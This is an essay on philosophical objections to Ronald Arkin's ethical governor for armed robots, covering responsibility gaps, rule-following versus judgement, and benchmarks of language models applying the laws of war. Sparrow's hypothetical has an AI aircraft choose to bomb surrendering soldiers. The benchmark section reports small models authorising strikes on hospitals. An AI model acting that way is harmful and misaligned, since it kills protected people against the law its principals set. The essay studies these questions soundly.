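# Philosophical objections to Ronald Arkin's ethical robots for war

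## Arkin's proposal to build the laws of war into armed robots

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the late 2000s that engineers could build armed robots that obey the laws of war, and that such robots might in time obey them better than human soldiers do. His work concerns autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The US Army Research Office supported the work, and his laboratory built a prototype of the software that would keep a robot's actions within the law. Several philosophers, including Robert Sparrow, Peter Asaro and Ryan Tonkens, think the project is mistaken, and some of the objections would apply even if the robots performed as well as Arkin hopes.

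International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Philosophers discuss many of the same rules under the name *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about how armies fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. The principle of distinction requires armies to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Proportionality requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive relative to the military advantage sought, so a commander may lawfully order a strike knowing that bystanders will probably die, if the target matters enough. A person who is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, is no longer a lawful target. Armies supplement these laws with rules of engagement, which are orders specifying when a force on a given mission may fire.

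Arkin's claim about robots and the laws of war is comparative. Writing in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin (2015) denied that an unmanned system would ever be perfectly ethical in battle, but was "convinced they can ultimately perform more ethically than human soldiers". A critic who argues from robots' mistakes therefore has to show that robots would make more mistakes than soldiers, or worse ones. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin suggested that if robots did perform more ethically than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He compared it to the one Human Rights Watch had seen in using precision-guided munitions in cities.

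### Why robots might do better than soldiers

The 2015 article gives six reasons for expecting this, all of them about future machines:

1. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at.
2. Engineers may develop sensors better suited to the battlefield than human eyes and ears.
3. Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement, such as anger and frustration.
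4. A robot can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the picture they already have. Arkin counts it among the causes of the shooting-down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988.
5. A robot could combine information from more sources, and far faster, before it fires.
6. A robot working in a team with soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations.

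Arkin expanded on some of these reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He proposed sensors such as wall-penetrating radar and seismic detectors, and he thought a robot observer's presence might make soldiers behave better. Not all of the reasons favour autonomy in particular. A remotely piloted aircraft also has no pilot aboard to protect, and a robot could report war crimes without carrying a weapon. But Arkin points out that abuses of Predator and Reaper drones occurred with a human operator directly in charge, which suggests that moving soldiers out of danger is not enough to prevent abuses.

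For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies heavily on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006, and asked about battlefield ethics for the first time in the series, according to the Army's announcement, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*), so the results do not describe all American troops in Iraq.

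About 10% of those questioned reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels. The table gives some of the other answers from Arkin's list, and its torture figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

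| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Arkin concluded that it seems unrealistic to expect normal human beings, "even when trained", to follow the laws of war amid the horror of the battlefield.

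The evidence does not fully support those last three words. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a short course that officers taught to one brigade in Iraq. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6% of 397 soldiers before the course to 5.0% of 421 afterwards, and the share who would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. These were self-reports from two different samples, with no randomised control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, a future robot should be compared with a well-trained and well-led soldier, and on these numbers such a soldier behaves noticeably better than the troops of 2006. Warner and colleagues also give somewhat different figures for the 2006 survey. By their count, 44% of soldiers would have reported a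 comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55%.

The survey also didn't measure the decision to open fire, which Arkin wants to control. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood 2007) explained that the survey defined mistreatment as theft, needless damage to property, and hitting or kicking. The survey is decent evidence that anger and combat stress go with misconduct, but weak evidence about how often soldiers kill unlawfully. For killing, Arkin cites a 1975 sociological study of Vietnam that counted witnesses and killers together. It found that all the men in heavy combat and a third of those in moderate combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants.

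### How the ethical governor works

The ethical governor is software that sits between a robot's controller and the hardware that carries out the controller's commands. It checks each lethal action the controller proposes and replaces any unethical one with a null response, so no attack takes place. In practice, an action counts as unethical if it breaks the encoded constraints or exceeds the limits on civilian harm. Arkin took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

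A constraint is a small record. It contains a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin in the laws of war or the rules of engagement, a classification, a short and a long description for human readers, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical form that the machine can evaluate. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for instance, has this logical form:

*TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

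If both halves are true, the attack is forbidden. The robot stores constraints from the laws of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. It stores constraints from a mission's rules of engagement in a short-term memory.

The governor evaluates such formulas using true-or-false statements, such as whether the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility. A module called the evidence generator produces these statements from sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence. In Arkin's design, the perception system also gives each candidate target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty *λ*. Planners set a threshold *τ* for each class before the mission. If the certainty is below the threshold, the robot may not attack the target, but it may manoeuvre to get a better look.

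The test runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has assumed responsibility. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, would record who that person is. The governor first checks that the target is sufficiently identified. It then evaluates every active prohibition, and any one that applies stops the attack. Finally, it checks for an obligation to attack. At least one must apply, so the robot fires only if someone has already required attacks on targets of this kind. Writing for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin described this obligation as coming from a human commander. If an identified target has since surrendered or been wounded too badly to fight, the program reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

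If an attack passes, the program estimates the civilian harm it would cause. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and searches the positions from which the robot could release it, discarding any that would break a prohibition. It estimates casualties and structural damage for each remaining position and keeps the one with the lowest total. It then checks a table of how much collateral damage is allowed at each level of military necessity, from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. If the best position would still cause too much harm, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack. The designers made up the numbers in the table and the weapon statistics for demonstration.

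One of their scenarios illustrates all of these steps. A simulated unmanned aircraft carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it has permission to attack. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposes to attack. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy itself, and the aircraft has an obligation to engage enemy convoys, so the program moves on to the estimate. Some release positions for the bomb would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than the mission's necessity level of 2 permits. Eventually the program finds a position that spares both buildings and allows the strike, although the people in the taxi may die.

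In the designers' invented statistics, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet. The program did not evaluate the missile in the taxi example because it moves to a weaker weapon only when the stronger one fails the test. Accepting more danger to noncombatants for a better chance of destroying the target may be right, but it is a judgement about proportionality, which the designers made in advance when they set the search order and filled in the table.

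In the other published scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark; the constraint does not refer to funerals.

### What Arkin assumed, and what he does not claim

The demonstration took place in MissionLab, a simulation program from Arkin's own laboratory. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop. In both scenarios the aircraft had correctly and confidently identified the enemy before the governor began its work. The designers acknowledged that accurate target identification, with usable measures of uncertainty, was a major assumption of the research. The demonstration therefore shows that the logic gives the intended answers when the facts it receives are true. It did not test whether a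 robot could tell a fighter from a farmer or notice that a wounded man has stopped fighting, which is much of the difficulty of distinction.

Arkin described the prototype as "baby-steps" and listed target discrimination and the recognition of people *hors de combat* among the profound technical challenges ahead. In the UNODA chapter, he added that the rules themselves pose a difficulty because ethical codes and laws tend to be abstract, the meaning of their terms depends on context, and two rules can conflict in the same situation with no clear way to decide which prevails.

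Arkin also does not claim that the robot would be a moral agent, a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them and be blamed or praised for what it does. He uses "autonomy" as roboticists do, to mean a machine's ability to pick out and attack a target without further human intervention once a person has given it the task. He holds that a human must always bear responsibility for the robot's use because the robot has no moral agency.

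Arkin thought robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and in 2017 he estimated that they might be used on the battlefield in a decade or two. He backed a moratorium in the meantime. Even then, he would confine the robots to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, where what he calls bounded morality might be enough. They would work beside soldiers in high-intensity wars between states. He excluded counterinsurgency, where the chance of meeting civilians is greater. This limit fits poorly with his evidence, because the misconduct he documents most fully comes from the Iraq survey, whose troops were fighting an insurgency.

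Arkin's critics raise three questions. The first is who else must answer for what the robot does if the robot cannot, and Sparrow doubts that anyone fairly could. The second is whether encoded rules can replace judgement, for example when a taxi is parked beside the convoy. The third is whether a machine may decide to kill a person at all, even if the first two questions have good answers and the robot spares more civilians than a soldier would.

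## Who answers for a wrongful killing by a robot

Arkin's robot has no moral agency, so he wants a person to answer for what it does. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that no person could fairly be held responsible for what some robots do. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the attack would frighten other enemy troops. No targeting error or confusion about orders is involved. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

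### The argument and its premises

1. An army fights justly only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, it is unfair to hold its designers or programmers responsible.
3. It is also unfair to hold the commander who ordered its use responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
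6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The argument would apply even to a robot that committed fewer crimes than human soldiers, so Arkin's comparison between the two does not answer it.

Sparrow defends premise 1 mainly by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy, he writes, we treat that enemy "like vermin". The dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifiable criminals. He allows that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that typically causes such deaths, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

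The programmers would be to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is harder to excuse. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and we hold the officer responsible if one does. Sparrow agrees that an officer who used an autonomous weapon would be responsible in the same way if "autonomous" meant only "somewhat unpredictable". But the weapons he means choose their own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. He argues that at some point, punishing the officer would mean punishing one agent for another's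 decision.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as deserving praise or blame, and therefore reward or punishment, and that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A robot capable of that would be a moral person whose death in battle should trouble us as much as a human soldier's, so the army would gain nothing by sending it instead of a human.

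Sparrow uses child soldiers as a real-life example of beings who are autonomous enough to relieve others of responsibility but unable to bear it themselves. Children make real decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but children don't understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. He expects autonomous weapons to stay in this in-between position for the foreseeable future. An army could punish the commander anyway, but it would then be wronging its own officer to meet an obligation to the enemy.

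Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time. Sparrow doubts that armies would keep to this requirement, because air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions and the communication link to a human operator is an obvious target.

### Whether the argument reaches Arkin's robot

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for machines that learn and so behave in ways their operators can no longer predict. Sparrow's gap is narrower. Simpson and Müller explain in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that it concerns machines with some ability to act for reasons and choose their own ends.

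Arkin's governor has no such ability, because it applies constraints that people have written. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) did not advocate opaque forms of machine learning for any of the ethical components. One component can adjust the constraints, but only between missions, and the operator must receive an explanation of each change before the robot goes out again. Matthias himself had accepted that people can inspect and correct a machine that stores its facts and rules as explicit symbols.

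So the argument as Sparrow first stated it does not apply to the robot Arkin designed. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, object that Arkin's proposal "misses the point" because it closes the responsibility gap by removing the robot's freedom to choose its ends. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to solve a puzzle about free machines. But Arkin was designing a weapon, and restricting its freedom is a good way to avoid a problem that only freer weapons have.

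By 2016 Sparrow suspected that his earlier argument depended on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he was then using to define autonomous weapons. He thought some weapons then in early development would probably have no agency at all and would arguably just transmit their commanders' intentions. He based his objection instead on respect for the people such weapons kill.

Matthias's broader gap is a more serious problem for Arkin's proposal. The restriction on opaque learning covers the ethical components, but the governor also depends on a perception system to classify people as combatants. If engineers trained that system on examples and it misclassified surrendering men as a fighting unit, the governor could permit the attack even though it had applied every rule correctly. Nobody would have decided to kill surrendering men, and perhaps the mistake could not have been foreseen.

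### What the responsibility advisor records

Arkin's answer to Sparrow is the responsibility advisor, a program meant to settle who is responsible before the robot leaves. In the prototype, an operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, which the program checks against a simulated military network. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The program displays the mission's obligations to attack one at a time, in plain language, with news stories that illustrate the ethical issues. The operator must accept each obligation, and then each prohibition that has changed since the training date. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

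Arkin and colleagues hold other people responsible too, including whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into a form the machine can use.

The designers also considered letting people overrule the governor. To permit an attack that the governor had blocked, two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, would each have to enter a code. The operator would first have to check off every constraint the attack would violate from a list shown by the program. The program would then immediately report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The robot would now count as an extension of the soldier, and the people who had overruled the governor would bear all the responsibility. Stopping an attack would take only one operator and no explanation. The designers thought it might be wiser to leave out the power to permit blocked attacks,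 so that the system could err only by holding its fire.

They tried out the advisor by having an experimenter play a naive user on two missions. One was the cemetery scenario, and the other followed video footage in which an Apache helicopter fired on three insurgents and its pilot was then told to kill the wounded one. The program displayed the relevant rules both times, but these trials did not test whether reading the rules changes what an operator does.

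When people override the governor, it is fair to blame them, because the record shows that two named people saw the rule, read the warning and went ahead. The record gives much weaker grounds for blame when the robot does wrong because someone wrote a rule badly or the software misapplied it. The operator has agreed to answer for the mission but may have had no way of knowing about the fault. Sparrow's objection was that blaming the commander would be unfair, not that the commander would be hard to identify, and a signature does not give anyone more control over the robot.

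*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, places more trust in records. It argues that human decisions in battle have always been opaque, while an AI system can store the information it considered and the options it rejected. This audit trail would supply the evidence for holding a commander to account, but it might equally show that the commander had taken every reasonable care. The chapter argues more convincingly that the real ethical problem is insufficient predictability, since an officer who has good reason to know how a robot will behave can fairly be held responsible for sending it.

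### Whether the commander can fairly answer

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against premise 3. They point to the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa. In their view, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give weapons to anyone not competent to use them, just as it is to hand a learner driver the keys and walk away.

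Sparrow's best answer is that this negligence depends on the child's incompetence. If a robot has passed demanding tests and commits fewer crimes than human soldiers, as Arkin hopes, sending it is not obviously negligent, and the comparison with Kony no longer helps.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman relies on the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which covers what commanders should have known as well as what they knew. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and Schieman argues that the officers who kept him on duty share the blame. Sparrow's case differs because there may have been no such warning, and there is no human killer to put on trial.

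Schieman answers the charge of unfairness with "so much the worse for fairness", because only commanders can set the conditions for lawful killing. He describes how they did so with Captor, an American naval mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The navy managed the risk to civilian ships by choosing where and when to lay the mines. Arkin takes the same approach when he restricts his robots to narrow missions. This approach shows how to use a limited weapon carefully, but a commander who has taken all this care does not seem to deserve punishment if the weapon still kills the wrong people.

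Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if and only if they gave it. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in similar situations it would bomb something else or nothing. But she does control the broader outcome that the drone goes out and bombs some target or none, and Himmelreich concludes that she can be responsible for taking that risk. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer is plainly responsible, even though he does not control which victim dies.

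The killer wanted someone to die, so Himmelreich's other example is closer to the commander's position. In it, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The team head must explain the decision and may owe an apology, but is not necessarily to blame. Sparrow could accept all this and reply that the commander is answering for sending the drone, which nobody doubted she controlled, and that nobody is yet answering for the killing of the prisoners.

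How to settle the disagreement depends on what premise 1 requires. Himmelreich has found the right person if it requires someone to explain to the relatives why the army took the risk, but not if it requires someone who deserves punishment, at least where the commander took reasonable care. Sparrow supports both readings, since he asks for an explanation when he defends premise 1 and for someone we can punish when he rules out holding the machine responsible.

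Champagne and Tonkens deny premise 5. They agree that it would be unfair to blame a commander afterwards, but they think a president or general could accept the blame beforehand, as a ship's captain accepts blame for what the officers aboard do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Whoever signed would have to consent freely, and would also take the credit if the robots behaved well. If nobody was willing to sign, the army should not deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and suggest that asking officers whether they would sign might be enough to stop the weapons from being developed.

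Consent makes the penalty fairer, because the signatory knew the terms, but it does not make the signatory guilty. If a volunteer agreed in advance to serve any sentence a murderer might receive, the court would have somebody to imprison, but the murderer would still not have answered for the crime. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate this kind of objection and reply that moral responsibility need not follow causation. Few people would accept that about murder, and it is not clear why war should be different. Their proposal is more convincing as a deterrent, since a general who expects punishment for whatever the robots do has a strong reason to keep unreliable ones out of battle.

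### Deaths that are nobody's fault

If the makers and the commander were all careful and the robot still killed someone it should not have, Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame. They deny that this makes the weapon impermissible, so they reject premise 1 as Sparrow uses it. They draw on ordinary engineering, where every system has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires of it, given its value and the consequences of failure. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, but if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, if an antimalarial drug causes hallucinations rarely enough, the company that sells it may owe compensation to a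 patient who has them without being blameworthy for selling it.

For armed robots they set two conditions. The robots must expose the other side's noncombatants to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. The first condition is close to Arkin's comparison with human soldiers, but Simpson and Müller do not defend it by adding up the lives saved. They imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which means 40 expected deaths:

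| Policy | Effect on individual risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal but acceptable | Disappears for 10 million people, falls to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

The unfair policy makes a million people less safe for the sake of the others, whereas the acceptable policy makes everyone safer, though some gain more. Robots that met the two conditions would resemble the acceptable policy, because they would remove the risk to one side's soldiers and reduce the risk to the other side's noncombatants.

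Sparrow already allows for accidents, so he could accept the verdict on the flood, but he would refuse to treat a machine's decision to bomb prisoners the same way. Simpson and Müller largely avoid this disagreement, because they apply their reasoning about the flood to machines whose ends the programmers have fixed, and they use the argument from negligence for anything closer to a free agent. Their account therefore suits a robot like Arkin's better than the aircraft in Sparrow's example. It also requires comparing the risks from robots with those from human forces, which they call a deep and difficult question. They expect robots to meet their conditions most easily where there are few civilians, such as underwater or in air-to-air combat.

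### Whether a weapon can decide without being responsible

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2018) argues that Sparrow's idea of an autonomous weapon is incoherent because premises 2, 3 and 4 cannot all be true of the same machine. Robillard (2025) restated the argument in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre. On this argument, there is no gap in responsibility, whether or not the weapon is a genuine agent that makes decisions. If it is, it is responsible for those decisions, and it also has rights, or at least interests, that we must consider. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it, as it does when any large organisation causes harm.

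The child soldier is again Sparrow's best answer. A ten-year-old can decide to kill without being fully responsible for it. Simpson and Müller accept this, though they reject Sparrow's conclusion. They think nobody was fully responsible for the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler killed by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. Robillard believes that no AI system will ever be conscious, and he may be right that no machine will ever resemble those boys. But that would not show it is incoherent to think a machine could decide to kill without being fully responsible.

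Cogley argues against premise 4 in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He claims that a useful military robot would need "machine guilt", an internal state that responds to human criticism by changing how the robot represents right and wrong actions. He thinks such a robot could be blameworthy even if it felt no pain. Sparrow would call this correction rather than punishment. Champagne and Tonkens similarly argue that reprogramming a violent robot may prevent another atrocity without punishing the robot for the last one.

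If the machine cannot answer for a killing, Robillard's position requires the people behind it to share the responsibility. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) similarly proposes collective responsibility to deal with the responsibility gap. Sharing responsibility works well when several people were each at fault, but it helps less when everyone was careful. In those cases Robillard accepts that genuine accidents happen, with autonomous weapons as with anything else. His practical worry is that designers who believe in a responsibility gap will think themselves "off the hook". Closing the gap does not commit anyone to Arkin's project, however. The 2025 article still calls for a ban on weapons that operate with no human in or on the loop, and would allow human-supervised ones only under restrictive conditions.

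## Whether following rules amounts to moral judgement

Even if a commander can fairly answer for what Arkin's robot does, the robot must still tell lawful attacks from unlawful ones, and many critics doubt that encoded rules are enough. Some argue that the rules need interpretation, which a machine may do badly. Others argue that a machine can't act for moral reasons even when it does the right thing, or that a good soldier has traits, such as mercy, that no program supplies. Better technology could solve the problem of interpretation, but it wouldn't enable a machine to act for moral reasons, and it might do little to give it mercy.

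### Three tests and one shopkeeper

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross has published guidance on what counts as direct participation, and Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, uses it to argue against programming the laws of war into a machine. An act must pass three tests:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
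- **Direct causation.** The harm follows in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict at another's expense. Defending oneself or others against unlawful violence does not count, and neither does civil unrest.

A hypothetical shopkeeper owns a rifle and has a cousin in an armed group, whom he telephones whenever an army patrol passes. A robot watching the shop is assumed to see him clearly and to have heard every call, which sets aside problems of perception.

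The shopkeeper's calls pass the threshold of harm if his cousin's group uses them to plan ambushes, but not if the cousin only wants to know when to keep his children indoors. The shopkeeper might use the same words in either case, so the robot has to work out what the cousin will do with the information.

A call injures nobody by itself, so it meets the test of direct causation only if it is an integral part of a coordinated operation. A lookout who reports a patrol's position to fighters waiting at the next corner is clearly part of such an operation. A man who mentions among the family news that soldiers usually come at noon is probably not taking part in one. The shopkeeper's call may fall anywhere between these cases, and no sensor can detect whether it is gossip or reconnaissance.

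Suppose he now picks up the rifle and aims at the patrol. If he wants to help his cousin's group, the act has a belligerent nexus. If the soldiers are beating his neighbour, he may be defending someone against unlawful violence, in which case he keeps his protection. The robot would have to judge the conduct of its own side to apply this test.

Arkin's programmers could add a constraint that forbids attacks on civilians who are not participating directly. The governor would evaluate this constraint easily, because it needs only a true or false value for whether a civilian is participating directly. But another part of the system has to supply that value, and the rule doesn't include a method for determining it. Arkin's certainty threshold helps when the robot can't tell a rifle from an umbrella. It helps less here, because the robot could be certain of every physical fact and still have to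 decide whether a civilian's calls were integral to an ambush.

Asaro points out that the Red Cross calls these tests guidelines, not rules, and that they need interpretation in a way the rules of chess don't. MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends autonomous weapons, takes nearly the opposite view. He sees structural similarities between automata and both law and morality, and he wants to automate the administration of law as far as possible because designers can leave human biases out of automata. The shopkeeper's case supports Asaro's view that somebody has to exercise judgement, but it doesn't show that only a human being could do so.

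### Meanings, and knowing when to ask

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds similar cases: in many war zones, men carry guns as a matter of honour, and an unconscious soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. But his main objection to the governor is that ethics is "a realm of meanings". Whether an intentional killing is murder depends on whether it was self-defence, an act between combatants in a declared war, or a sentence after a fair trial, so a machine would have to apply concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice. Even a complete list of exceptions would not explain why murder is a great evil, which Sparrow thinks we understand only through a wider network of moral and emotional responses.

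Arkin can accept much of this, because he does not claim that the governor understands murder. A soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears a court martial still obeys the law. Sparrow's point matters most where the robot can't apply a rule correctly without understanding its purpose, as with the shopkeeper.

Sparrow argues that having the robot ask a person when it is unsure would remove two of the main military advantages of autonomy, speed and the ability to fight without a communication link. He also thinks that recognising a hard ethical question takes as much ethical skill as answering it, so a machine that judges badly can't be trusted to detect when its judgement is unreliable.

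That second reply is too strong. People often recognise that a question is beyond them, and engineers could make a robot refer to a human every case that has a crude warning sign, such as a target without a uniform. The robot would then refer the shopkeeper's case. But designers can choose signs only for difficulties they foresee, and a uniformed soldier too badly wounded to fight might show none of those signs.

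### Whether moral judgement can be codified

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned the worry about rules into a general argument in 2015. They deny codifiability, the thesis that correct moral judgement can be fully stated as rules that can be applied without further judgement. John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), gives a simple version of their argument:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
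2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

For premise 2, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that mechanically applying a moral code, however carefully written, would sometimes give answers that struck us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Purves and his colleagues add that even John Stuart Mill, who believed in a general moral principle, thought rules of conduct always needed exceptions.

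They write that, if they are right, this objection will apply to "future iterations of AI into perpetuity". Danaher thinks both premises are too uncertain to support such a strong claim. His best reply, to premise 1, is that a machine can learn from a large set of examples without anyone first stating the principles behind them.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that a trained system is still a program, so any judgement it has must be codified inside it. But then premise 2 would have to mean that no program, even a trained one, could match human moral judgement, and McDowell's argument about codes that people write down does not establish that. They also suggest that moral judgement may need consciousness or practical wisdom, which they doubt a computer could have. This may be true, but it is a separate argument and would need its own defence even if moral judgement could be codified.

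The reply from machine learning helps Arkin less than it helps other defenders of autonomous weapons, because his governor does consist of written rules, so premise 1 is true of it. He could replace the rules with a trained model, but a model that nobody can inspect would bring back the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

### How well AI models apply the laws of war

Some of the critics' claims depended on the technology of their time. In 2012, Asaro wrote that no known algorithm could draw insight from contradictory perspectives on a legal case. In 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer judging proportionality without human-level general intelligence. Large language models can now discuss competing interpretations of a law, and researchers have begun to measure how well these models apply the laws of war.

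Language models usually refuse to help with obvious violations. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations such as attacks on civilians. Refusal rates were high, and the best model explained its refusals 80% of the time. But the prompts lacked the ambiguity and disguise of real attempts at misuse, and the paper calls the models' ability to refuse fragile.

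In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a harder test, asking them to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. They measured how often each model's recommendation complied with the law and how many of the relevant legal constraints the model mentioned.

| Models | Recommendations that complied | Constraints identified |
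|---|---|---|
| Three large commercial models | 85.0–92.0% | 82.5–90.4% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% | 70.1–78.3% |
| Three small models, run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% | 25.4–30.2% |

The small models' low scores matter because a weapon that has lost contact with its base could not consult a large model in a distant data centre and would have to rely on the computer it carries. Compressing the small models to make them faster reduced compliance further, in one case from 31.0% to 7.5%, and they still usually missed a five-second deadline. These figures will date quickly, because a large aircraft could carry better hardware than a laptop and laboratories have released stronger models since the tests in early 2026.

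Li and colleagues also found that models complied more often when they identified more of the constraints. They conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to identify a constraint, rather than disregarding one it had identified. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. This supports Sparrow's doubts about robots that ask for help, since a model is unlikely to refer a problem to anyone if it has failed to identify it.

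The benchmark can't settle whether moral judgement can be codified, because its grading assumes that it can. Three experts in military law turned principles such as proportionality into checklists, and three of the nine language models being tested used the checklists to grade the answers. If McDowell is right, there will be cases where following the checklist gives the wrong answer, and a model that followed it would still score full marks. The scores also don't test Arkin's comparison, which would require giving human officers the same scenarios.

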